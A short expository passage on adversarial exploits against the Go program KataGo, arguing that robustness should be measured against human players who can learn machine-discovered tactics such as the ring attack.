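Results against people also matter when people are the intended opponents. The gift attack on KataGo exposes a weakness, but Pelrine could make it work only when KataGo hardly searched. For a company that sells a game, a fault that only another program can exploit may be less urgent than one that players can copy from a short video. The right measure in that case is the agent's win rate against the company's future customers, including after they have had months to study it and share what they find.

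People can also learn tactics that a machine discovered, as Pelrine did with the ring attack. The attacking program's games had already proved that the weakness existed, but it took a match with a human player to show whether a person could exploit it.
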